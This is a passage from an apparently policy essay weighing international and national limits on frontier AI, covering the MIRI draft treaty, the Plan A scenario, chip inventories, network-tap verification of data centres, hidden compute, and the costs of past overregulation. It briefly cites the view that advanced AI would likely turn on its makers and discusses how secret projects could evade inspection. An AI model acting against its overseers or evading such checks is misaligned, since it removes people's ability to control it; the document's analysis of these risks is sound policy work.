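To control what a company does with an unreleased model, a government has to control training and internal use, which happen in data centres that outsiders rarely see. A licensing law or Senator Sanders's permanent ban would make some of this work illegal in the United States. But the fourth premise, that radical measures would reduce the harm, holds only if officials can tell who is breaking the rules and foreign developers do not continue the work. Two proposals, a draft treaty from November 2025 and a July 2026 scenario called Plan A, address these problems in detail.

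Both measures work by controlling chips, which are harder to copy and hide than software. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. These come from a handful of factories, and the largest sites that house them use as much power as a medium-sized city.

### A treaty to hold AI where it is

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a fifteen-article treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would stop AI from becoming much more capable, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

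| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training above 10²² operations but within those limits | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only at a declared, monitored site |

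These limits are low. The FRONTIER Act starts to apply at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty bans training. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a low number partly because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

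The rule about chips helps enforce the rule about training. Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group with too few chips to require registration could not easily train a banned model.

The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the missing compute. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, the design of better AI chips, and ways of spreading training over many small sites. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue, and some of it could exceed the training limit.

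Governments would enforce the research rules by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. But millions of people know the basics, and a small group working on an unusual idea with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

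The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Members would have 120 days to register their larger groups of chips and move them to declared sites. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored training run in person. Countries that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

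Members would normally begin by imposing sanctions and visa bans on a violator. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression.

As written, the inspection procedure has a serious weakness because it lets China or the United States veto an inspection of its own territory. A country that suspects a secret site in another can request a "challenge inspection", but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this mechanism, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies as a second check, but they may find grounds for suspicion without being able to confirm whether a secret site exists.

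### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* makes its recommendation through a story in which the American and Chinese governments strike a deal in the late 2020s and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would let AI improve under supervision, whereas the MIRI treaty would keep AI capabilities roughly constant.

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country may audit. Each government would regulate its own companies, which could keep training and selling models below a ceiling on capabilities. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, then use those systems, confined to guarded data centres, to work on alignment.

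Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo hopes that this "total research transparency" would expose dangerous practices and prevent any company from getting far ahead. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. It says governments would probably settle for something weaker, based on outside audits.

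The same feature makes the deal hard to negotiate. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification can only show whether each side is keeping to terms both have accepted, so it does not solve this problem.

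*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no real procedure for making decisions. That matters a great deal for a ceiling that two rivals must raise together. If American officials thought a new level was safe and Chinese officials did not, someone would need the authority to decide. The MIRI draft requires consensus for any change.

### Following the chips from factory to audit

Both proposals need a series of checks. Governments and companies already have methods for many of these, but methods for finding out what a chip is computing are still in development.

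| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Few manufacturers, sales records, export controls | Joint audits by the United States and China |
| Find existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity data | A complete inventory |
| Move them to declared sites | Large data centres that inspectors could monitor where they are | Secure space for chips from small sites |
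| Record what each site does | Designs for recording devices | Devices that both countries have tested and trust |
| Check the records | A small pilot in development | A working system for a whole data centre |
| Search for secret sites | Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | An agreed right to inspect |

New chips are the easiest part to monitor because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. China is building its own supply chain, so auditors would need access to Chinese factories too.

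Existing chips are harder to find, especially in small groups. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate any site with 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The rule's 16-chip threshold is therefore well below what inspectors could reliably detect.

Public information would not be nearly enough to locate the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Satellite images can fill some gaps, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found construction that did not match what companies had announced. Plan A would also use manufacturers' customer records and projects that these would trace 98.5% of existing chips, according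 to Astral Codex Ten. That is plausible for chips in giant data centres, but no government has tried such a search.

The inventory would also have to cover far more than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and much of it belongs to other users. If the stock keeps growing at that rate, each year of delay would leave considerably more compute to find.

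Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to learn what the chips are doing without exposing the owner's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that begins by placing a network tap, a device that reads passing data, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap turns the data into a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors keep these hashes, while the data stays with the owner.

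Later, the inspectors pick some records at random, and the owner has to produce data that match the hashes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the next step, in which computers with no outside connection repeat the sampled work to check that it matches what the owner declared. The inspectors receive only an answer in an agreed format. They also compare the declared work with the site's total computing power, since a secret training run would leave some of that power unexplained.

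Random checks can be very effective. If 1% of an owner's records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The method works only for sites the inspectors know about.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Tapping the links between the chips inside is harder, because they carry far more data. Training that runs across several data centres is also difficult to verify, since the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure.

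Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot the company is building for a single rack of Nvidia chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended building the first fully verifiable data centre. Plan A estimates that the technology could be ready in one to two years, while Scher and colleagues estimate two to five years for on-chip controls that could withstand a competent government.

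A treaty could start before then, because it is much easier to confirm that a machine is off than to find out what it is computing. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would stay at the sites, and owners would have to turn off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than Plan A's supervised progress, but many people would lose services they rely on.

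### The chips nobody finds

Plan A assumes that each country will cheat as much as it can and hide 1.5% of its chips. It still estimates that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, mainly because auditors would be watching the factories, so the hidden stock could not grow much while the declared stock kept growing. In one version of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research, so open research would have about 200 times as much compute as the secret project.

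A rough calculation shows how this could lead to a decade's delay. In the simple model used earlier, if both sides have equal labour, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of experimental compute. With one two-hundredth of the compute, the secret project would work about 14 times more slowly (√200), so it would need about 14 years to do what the open projects could do in one. The gap would be wider if AI systems did most of the research, since they also need chips to run.

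One objection to total research transparency is that it would give the secret project most of the world's discoveries. Plan A would address this by having the open projects improve mainly through larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy. The ten-year estimate therefore depends on governments being able to steer research away from better algorithms, which they have never tried to do.

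A secret project could also do harm without winning a race to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. They calculate that 100,000 of these chips working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A site that size would be hard to hide, and splitting it up would slow the work. But a government that kept the project hidden could train one very capable model for hacking or weapons research long before it could automate AI research.

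### Better algorithms and published weights

Even a perfect inventory of chips would become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
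| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 22 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 100 days |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 11 days |

After a little over four years, a company could train the model without breaking the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. After eight, anyone with half a million dollars' worth of today's chips could do it in less than two weeks. A single breakthrough could shorten both periods. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, contributed as much as about two years of ordinary progress.

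The table probably exaggerates the danger, because a treaty would also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers find and test many improvements by running large experiments, and some methods help only very large models. A reader who discussed Plan A with its authors guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Sixteen chips might also have too little memory to train a large model efficiently.

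MIRI would ban the most dangerous research, whereas Plan A would publish it. One critic of Plan A, in the discussion that the AI Futures Project hosted, wanted only researchers with security clearances to have access to advanced knowledge, as with nuclear weapons. Another participant asked what would happen if those researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would then know the method and either could use it secretly on a few hidden chips. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news. Secrecy could delay such a discovery and limit how many people knew about it, but chip controls would be ineffective afterwards under either policy.

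AI's growing role in research creates a problem that the MIRI draft does not solve. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so they focused on training and allowed people to keep running those models. They warned that if models became able to automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control their use, which would be more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models are close to this point, if they have not already reached it. A treaty signed now would have to stop companies from using permitted models on permitted chips to do banned research, and inspectors would have to examine what the models were working on.

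Published weights pose a similar problem because no treaty can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept this and try to prevent large improvements to open-weight models by applying the stricter limit of 10²³ operations. But 16 unregistered H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days, compared with two years for the limit on new models. The treaty would therefore protect much less against people who modify an existing model than against people who train one from scratch. It would protect against misuse mainly by preventing the publication of stronger models.

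### National bans and international treaties

A national ban is easier to enforce than a treaty but covers fewer companies. American officials can inspect an American company, fine it and ask a court to shut it down, but they can't do this to a company in Beijing. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China together, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

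But catching up is easier than taking the lead. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, a national ban would gain more than six months, though Chinese companies might learn to manage without American research once they had to. He now wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, according to an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

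A national ban would fail visibly, because a foreign company would release a better model. But if one country secretly broke a treaty, the others might find out only once it had a decisive advantage, and the countries that had complied would be worse off for having done so. The treaty proposals therefore put a lot of effort into verification, which a national ban needs much less.

Treaties can also collapse openly. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Plan A expects its own deal to fall apart eventually and aims to finish the most important work within a decade or two.

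If a deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than before it. Kokotajlo points out that if companies kept building data centres during a slowdown, they could resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. He therefore wants governments to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. The MIRI draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its chips. A country that leaves because it wants superintelligence is unlikely to comply willingly, so both safeguards depend on threats.

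Threats to bomb data centres are much more credible against some countries than others. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Bombing a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war. The main deterrent for either country would be that if it cheated, the other would start racing too.

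### What nuclear arms control shows

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept limits and inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to give up thousands of warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits to check that they did. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with cameras, sensors and seals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and only a few countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside it.

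The test ban treaty of 1963 shows the value of limits that inspectors can check. It left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise begin with the largest data centres, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an alternative to applying the 16-chip rule immediately.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weaker for the materials each requires. The enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb is hard to make and has few ordinary uses. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. AI chips are also hard to make, and fewer companies can make the best ones than can enrich uranium. But companies have already sold millions of them for ordinary business, the same chip can run a customer-service program or train a dangerous model, and the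 number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Stolen model weights can also be copied without limit, unlike a stolen bomb. Chips are therefore a good point of control for the next few years but a poor one in the long term.

A superintelligence treaty would also need a better record than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world has lived with this so far, but a single failure of a superintelligence treaty could be fatal if Scher and colleagues are right.

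An AI treaty is easier than a nuclear one in one respect. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to attack it, but Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI built under present conditions would more likely than not turn on its makers. A government that believed this would have a reason to slow down even if its rival cheated. It would lose that reason if its leaders thought they could control the AI, so the treaty depends on leaders taking the risk of losing control seriously.

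### How much a partial delay is worth

Even a regime that lasts only a few years could be useful, because some work takes little time. A six-month pause, like the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, would give defenders time to fix many flaws in critical software.

Alignment probably needs longer. Kokotajlo expects it to take more than a year and doubts that human researchers could finish in a decade without help from AI. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short. Nobody knows how long the work would take, which is a reason to value even a delay that may prove too short. If the time needed were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 years, each extra year of delay, up to 20, would raise the chance of finishing by five percentage points.

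The calculation assumes that researchers use the time well and that the delay does not make the later race more dangerous. A pause that stopped only the most careful companies could leave a less careful one in front. Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as natural pandemics. Kokotajlo, who supports Plan A, still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if governments adopt it. Plan A gives only a 5–20% chance that anything like it will happen.

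The evidence supports a limited version of the fourth premise. A national ban would probably delay the most dangerous models by months, perhaps longer if foreign developers depend on American research. An agreement between the United States and China could delay them by several years if it began while the necessary chips were still scarce and easy to count. Neither would keep a dangerous capability out of reach permanently or do much about models that people have already downloaded.

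Some of the preparation is worthwhile even for governments that have not decided to restrict anything. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that early research and changes in state policy could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security. A register of large data centres and a tested way to inspect them would restrict developers very little. Without these measures, a government that imposed an emergency ban might have to order companies to switch off their chips without knowing where all the chips were.

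## What overreach would cost

The fifth premise is that radical measures would cost less than the harm they avert. An order to switch off every large group of chips would stop dangerous training, but it would also stop the medical research and customer service that run on the same machines. Most of the evidence against the premise comes from earlier technologies that governments restricted too tightly or in the wrong way. But if powerful AI arrives within a few years, as the argument assumes, some costs of regulation would be larger than they would be if progress were slow, and others would be smaller.

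### Nuclear power

Coal-fired power stations emit fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, whereas nuclear ones emit almost none. If regulation makes reactors too expensive, utilities burn more coal and gas, and the pollution kills people whom nobody thinks of as victims of regulation. Winter and Bullock think this has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths.

Estimates of the number differ widely, partly because the studies consider different scenarios. Kharecha and Hansen, two climate scientists, compared history with a world that had never used nuclear power. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study of what would have happened if coal plants had replaced America's reactors, and ZME Science's *Shutting down U.S. nuclear power plants* reports a similar MIT study that assumed a mix of replacements. *The Political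 Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) examines the reactors that countries did not build after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

| Estimate | Imagined change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen | No nuclear power anywhere, 1971–2009 | 1.8 million more deaths |
| National Research Council | Coal instead of all American reactors in 2005 | Thousands more deaths a year |
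| MIT | Coal, gas and renewables instead of all American reactors | 5,200 more deaths in a year |
| Makarin and colleagues | No slowdown in building after Chernobyl | 318 million years of life saved worldwide, 141 million of them in the US |

Only the last estimate concerns unbuilt reactors, and Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take it literally. They could not estimate the harm from accidents that those reactors might have caused. Their number also looks high, because it implies that the United States has lost about 4 million years of life a year since 1986. If closing every existing American reactor caused 5,200 deaths in a year, and each death took away 20 years of life, the loss would be about 100,000 years. American power stations used to be much dirtier, and the unbuilt reactors might have outnumbered the existing ones, but that hardly explains a fortyfold difference.

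Even if the missing American reactors would have saved only half as many lives as the existing ones do, the loss over 40 years would still be about 100,000 lives.

How many of those deaths regulation caused is a separate question. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for much of the rise in reactor costs. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing licences for a time and wrote hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to half-built plants. The median reactor under construction at the time that later opened cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

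In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) reply that the industry was already failing. Utilities made about 40% of all their reactor cancellations before 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to about 3%, and interest rates approached 20% soon after the accident. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

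The most detailed accounting falls between these views. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. It attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. Much of the rest came from a new design and from poor management that left workers waiting for tools and materials. Safety rules influenced some of those changes too, so 30% may understate their effect. Even *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, finds it difficult to separate the effects of rules from those of bad management.

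Regulation therefore accounts for a substantial share, but not all, of the lost benefits of nuclear power. The comparison with AI also depends on how long a restriction lasts. American nuclear construction stalled for decades, whereas a two-year delay to AI would postpone its benefits by two years.

If powerful AI is near, each of those years is worth more, because the delayed systems might cure diseases or, as Winter and Bullock suggest, help to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. But Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption weakens their own side's case against a short pause at the frontier. If hospitals and companies need many years to absorb the models that already exist, they would lose little at first by waiting for better ones. The loss would be largest where AI makes discoveries directly, as it already does in mathematics.

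### What data protection did to apps

A more recent case is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the market when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47%.

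Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages new apps also prevents some popular ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would eventually fall by 32%.

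The main weakness of this evidence is that the law applies to any company with European users, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. A survey of 650 developers in Germany provides some support. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The law also achieved some of its aims. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the research and found that companies collected less data, alongside widespread harm to companies and lower venture funding for technology firms.

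Most of the AI bills would affect far fewer businesses than the GDPR does. The GDPR applies even to a student with one app, while the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties begin at $5 billion in revenue. An audit costs little relative to that revenue, and even less if powerful AI is near and revenue keeps multiplying. Waiting for approval would cost these companies more than the paperwork would. Restrictions on open-weight models would be closer to the GDPR in their effects, because thousands of small developers build products on such models, and nobody could predict which of those products would have mattered.

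### Laws that miss their target

In 1992 record companies feared that people would use digital tape recorders to make perfect copies of music. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which made manufacturers pay royalties and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. The law did not cover ordinary computers, and within a few years people were copying music on them instead. Winter and Bullock cite it as an example of a legislature predicting the wrong technology. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet worked much better.

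California's SB 1047 could have failed in a similar way. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost at least $100 million at market prices. From 2027, an agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the cost threshold. A California State Assembly committee cited the fixed $100 million threshold as evidence that the bill's requirements were not onerous, since only new legislation could extend them to cheaper models.

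Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training cost at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour.

The $6 million figure covers only the official training of the model and excludes earlier research and experiments, so nobody could have produced the same model from scratch for that amount. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million.

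But the omitted costs would have made no difference under SB 1047, which counted only the computing power used to train the model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirty-fourth of the bill's threshold, and finds that it follows the usual relation between size and cost. Other companies could therefore expect to train similar models with similar computing power. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model could come close to the frontier while falling far below both thresholds. This does not prove that the bill would have let a dangerous model through, because nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 was dangerous.

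This problem grows if powerful AI is near. With the threefold yearly saving in compute described earlier, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $11 million in two years, or sooner if AI speeds up the research. Lawmakers can respond by regulating companies rather than individual models. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 to spare startups. The final law set it at $500 million for the main duties. A revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors before it sells anything. A threshold on total AI spending would be harder to stay under, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $1 billion. But California could hardly have inspected DeepSeek's laboratory in Hangzhou.

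### Rules that outlive their purpose

Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about 25 years, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. The agency had a reason at first, because some children in an early trial had developed rheumatic fever. The ban did not cause all the deaths in that time, since a strep A vaccine is hard to make and there was still none on the market twenty years after the ban ended.

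Such rules last partly because a regulator who approves something harmful will face angry victims, while people who would have benefited from a forbidden product rarely know it. Companies that have paid to comply may also want their competitors to bear the same expense.

Old rules can make people less safe. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies built fewer reactors after Chernobyl and kept old ones running past their planned retirement, although the old ones had more accidents. A licensing system for new AI models might also reduce safety if it kept people using older models with weaker safeguards.

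This problem is probably smaller if powerful AI is near. A rule that would become absurd after 25 years matters less if AI will transform the economy in five. Lawmakers can also set an expiry date, as the FRONTIER Act does for its emergency orders. But an expiry date would not address Dean Ball's worry that a badly designed law could do its harm during those few crucial years.

### Who benefits from strict rules

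An industry can also use regulation against its competitors, which is one form of capture. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies gave more money to politicians after Chernobyl, and that members of Congress who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers that relied more on fossil-fuel advertising published more articles opposing it. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against nuclear power more often but did not speak more about other public safety issues, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, another version of the study, adds that among democracies, the slowdown was greater in those with large fossil-fuel reserves.

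Some large companies benefited from the GDPR without having to lobby for it. Johnson reports that it hurt small firms more than large ones and left the market for data services more concentrated. A startup can't spread the cost of lawyers over millions of customers the way a large company can.

Exempting small AI developers avoids much of this problem, but the rules could still favor some large developers over others. Under SB 27's cap on the share of compute that goes to research, the company with the most chips could still do the most research, so the companies' current ranking would tend to persist. If powerful AI is near, a few months' lead could be worth a fortune, which gives companies more reason to influence the rules and makes this problem worse. The problem is easier to limit if the government pays for its own evaluators, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, than if companies pay the people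 who evaluate them.

### Encryption and the growth of state power

In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, as a kind of weapon. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the government restricted exports, proposed that every system include a "backdoor" for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

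Some of the damage lasted much longer. To comply with the export rules, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

The case shows that officials can overestimate the danger of a technology and fail to foresee its main uses. It also shows that courts and politics can correct the mistake. But the correction took most of a decade, which would be too slow if powerful AI were three years away. The comparison with AI is most convincing for abilities that mainly help defenders. Encryption protects far more people than it endangers, but nobody has made a similar argument for a model that could guide a beginner through building a virus.

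Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried that enforcement would have to keep escalating. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but governments have not had to rebuild the system every few years. With AI, they argue, a government that began by restricting open-weight models might also have to restrict paid access to closed ones, and could soon be deciding what research people may publish. The next powerful technology would then lead to similar demands.

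Training a model with a given ability gets cheaper as algorithms improve, so a law that keeps that ability out of reach has to lower its compute threshold just as quickly. The law would cover a few giant companies at first, then many ordinary ones, and eventually universities and hobbyists.

However, this follows from trying to keep a capability scarce permanently. A law that delays each new frontier model for six months, so that defenders can prepare, does not need to keep restricting older capabilities as they become cheaper. Its supporters can therefore answer Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where they would stop. That question is much harder for supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence, who would need controls that reach further every year.

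Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the Defense Department's decision in early 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If officials had the power to license AI, they might use it in a dispute like this one. Losing a licence could hurt a company more than losing military contracts, because it may then be unable to sell its models to anyone.

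On the other hand, the Defense Department did this without any licensing law, so the government would still have power over AI companies if such a law were rejected. A statute that lists the permitted grounds for an order and lets a court review it might restrain officials more than the improvised powers they have now.

Of the dangers of overreach, concentrated power grows most if powerful AI is near. Governments have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse to carry out an order. AI that could do their work would make refusal matter less, and an office that decided who could use such AI would have extraordinary power. Leaving AI companies alone would not solve the problem, because one of them might gain the same power without winning an election. So it matters a great deal whether several institutions have to agree to an order, whether the government must publish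 its reasons, and whether the same rules apply to its own AI projects.

### Ground lost to rival states

Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, because research would "almost certainly" continue in authoritarian states. The United States leads China by some months, and strict rules could erase that lead.

How quickly regulations would erode a lead in AI depends on what they restrict. Suppose an American company is six months ahead. A rule that halts its training shortens the lead by a month for every month it lasts. A rule that delays each release by 60 days, but lets the company keep training and using its models internally, makes customers wait but may barely slow the company's research. The second rule harms the lead less because it does less to control the most dangerous work, which happens before release.

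Grace questions whether rivals always take up what others renounce. Most countries have refrained from cloning people or editing the genes of embryos, without any explicit agreement, although these techniques might have made them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. These examples are encouraging but not very similar to AI. Genetic engineering would take a generation to give a country any advantage, and many people find it repugnant, whereas AI already brings in revenue and helps armies.

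If powerful AI is near, a lead of a few months matters more, because whoever builds it first might gain a decisive military advantage. That is a reason to fear delay only if the leading country could control the AI it built. Whether or not people think it could, they have reason to prefer restrictions that other countries share.

### What happens when a pause ends

Even a pause that every country respected could be followed by a sudden jump in capabilities. If a government forbids large training runs but companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, they can train a far more capable model as soon as the ban ends.

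The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. The table assumes that the world's stock of AI chips and the efficiency of algorithms each keep tripling every year, as estimated earlier, unless the pause stops them. It counts better algorithms as extra chips.

| What continues during a two-year pause in training | Increase available when it ends |
|---|---|
| Neither chip production nor work on algorithms | None |
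| Only one of them | 9 times |
| Both | 81 times |

The last figure is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models, and much research on algorithms needs large experiments. It also does not mean that a pause would bring dangerous AI sooner, since the same 81-fold increase would have happened over those two years without a pause.

Without a pause, powerful AI would arrive in stages. Researchers would test several models along the way, and the public might see a minor accident before a major one. A pause gives up those intermediate steps in return for two years of work on existing models. That is worthwhile if researchers already have more to learn from present models than they can manage, but not if alignment research depends on studying each new generation.

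If models are weak when a pause begins, a jump afterwards might still produce only moderately capable ones. But if AI is close to the level of top experts by then, a jump could carry it past the point where people can notice and correct its mistakes. This risk grows as powerful AI gets closer. Governments can reduce it by limiting chips as well as training, or by raising the permitted level in steps, as Plan A would. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the rate of growth might avoid the problem altogether, as long as they do not lapse all at once.

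### The rules that follow a disaster

Supporters of strict rules can also use the history of nuclear power to make their case. The accident at Three Mile Island exposed people nearby to an average of about a sixth of the radiation from a chest X-ray, and the Breakthrough Institute reports that long-term studies detected no effect on public health. Yet the accident led to a halt in licensing and hundreds of new requirements. If such a small accident can provoke that reaction, people who fear overreach should want to prevent the first serious AI disaster.

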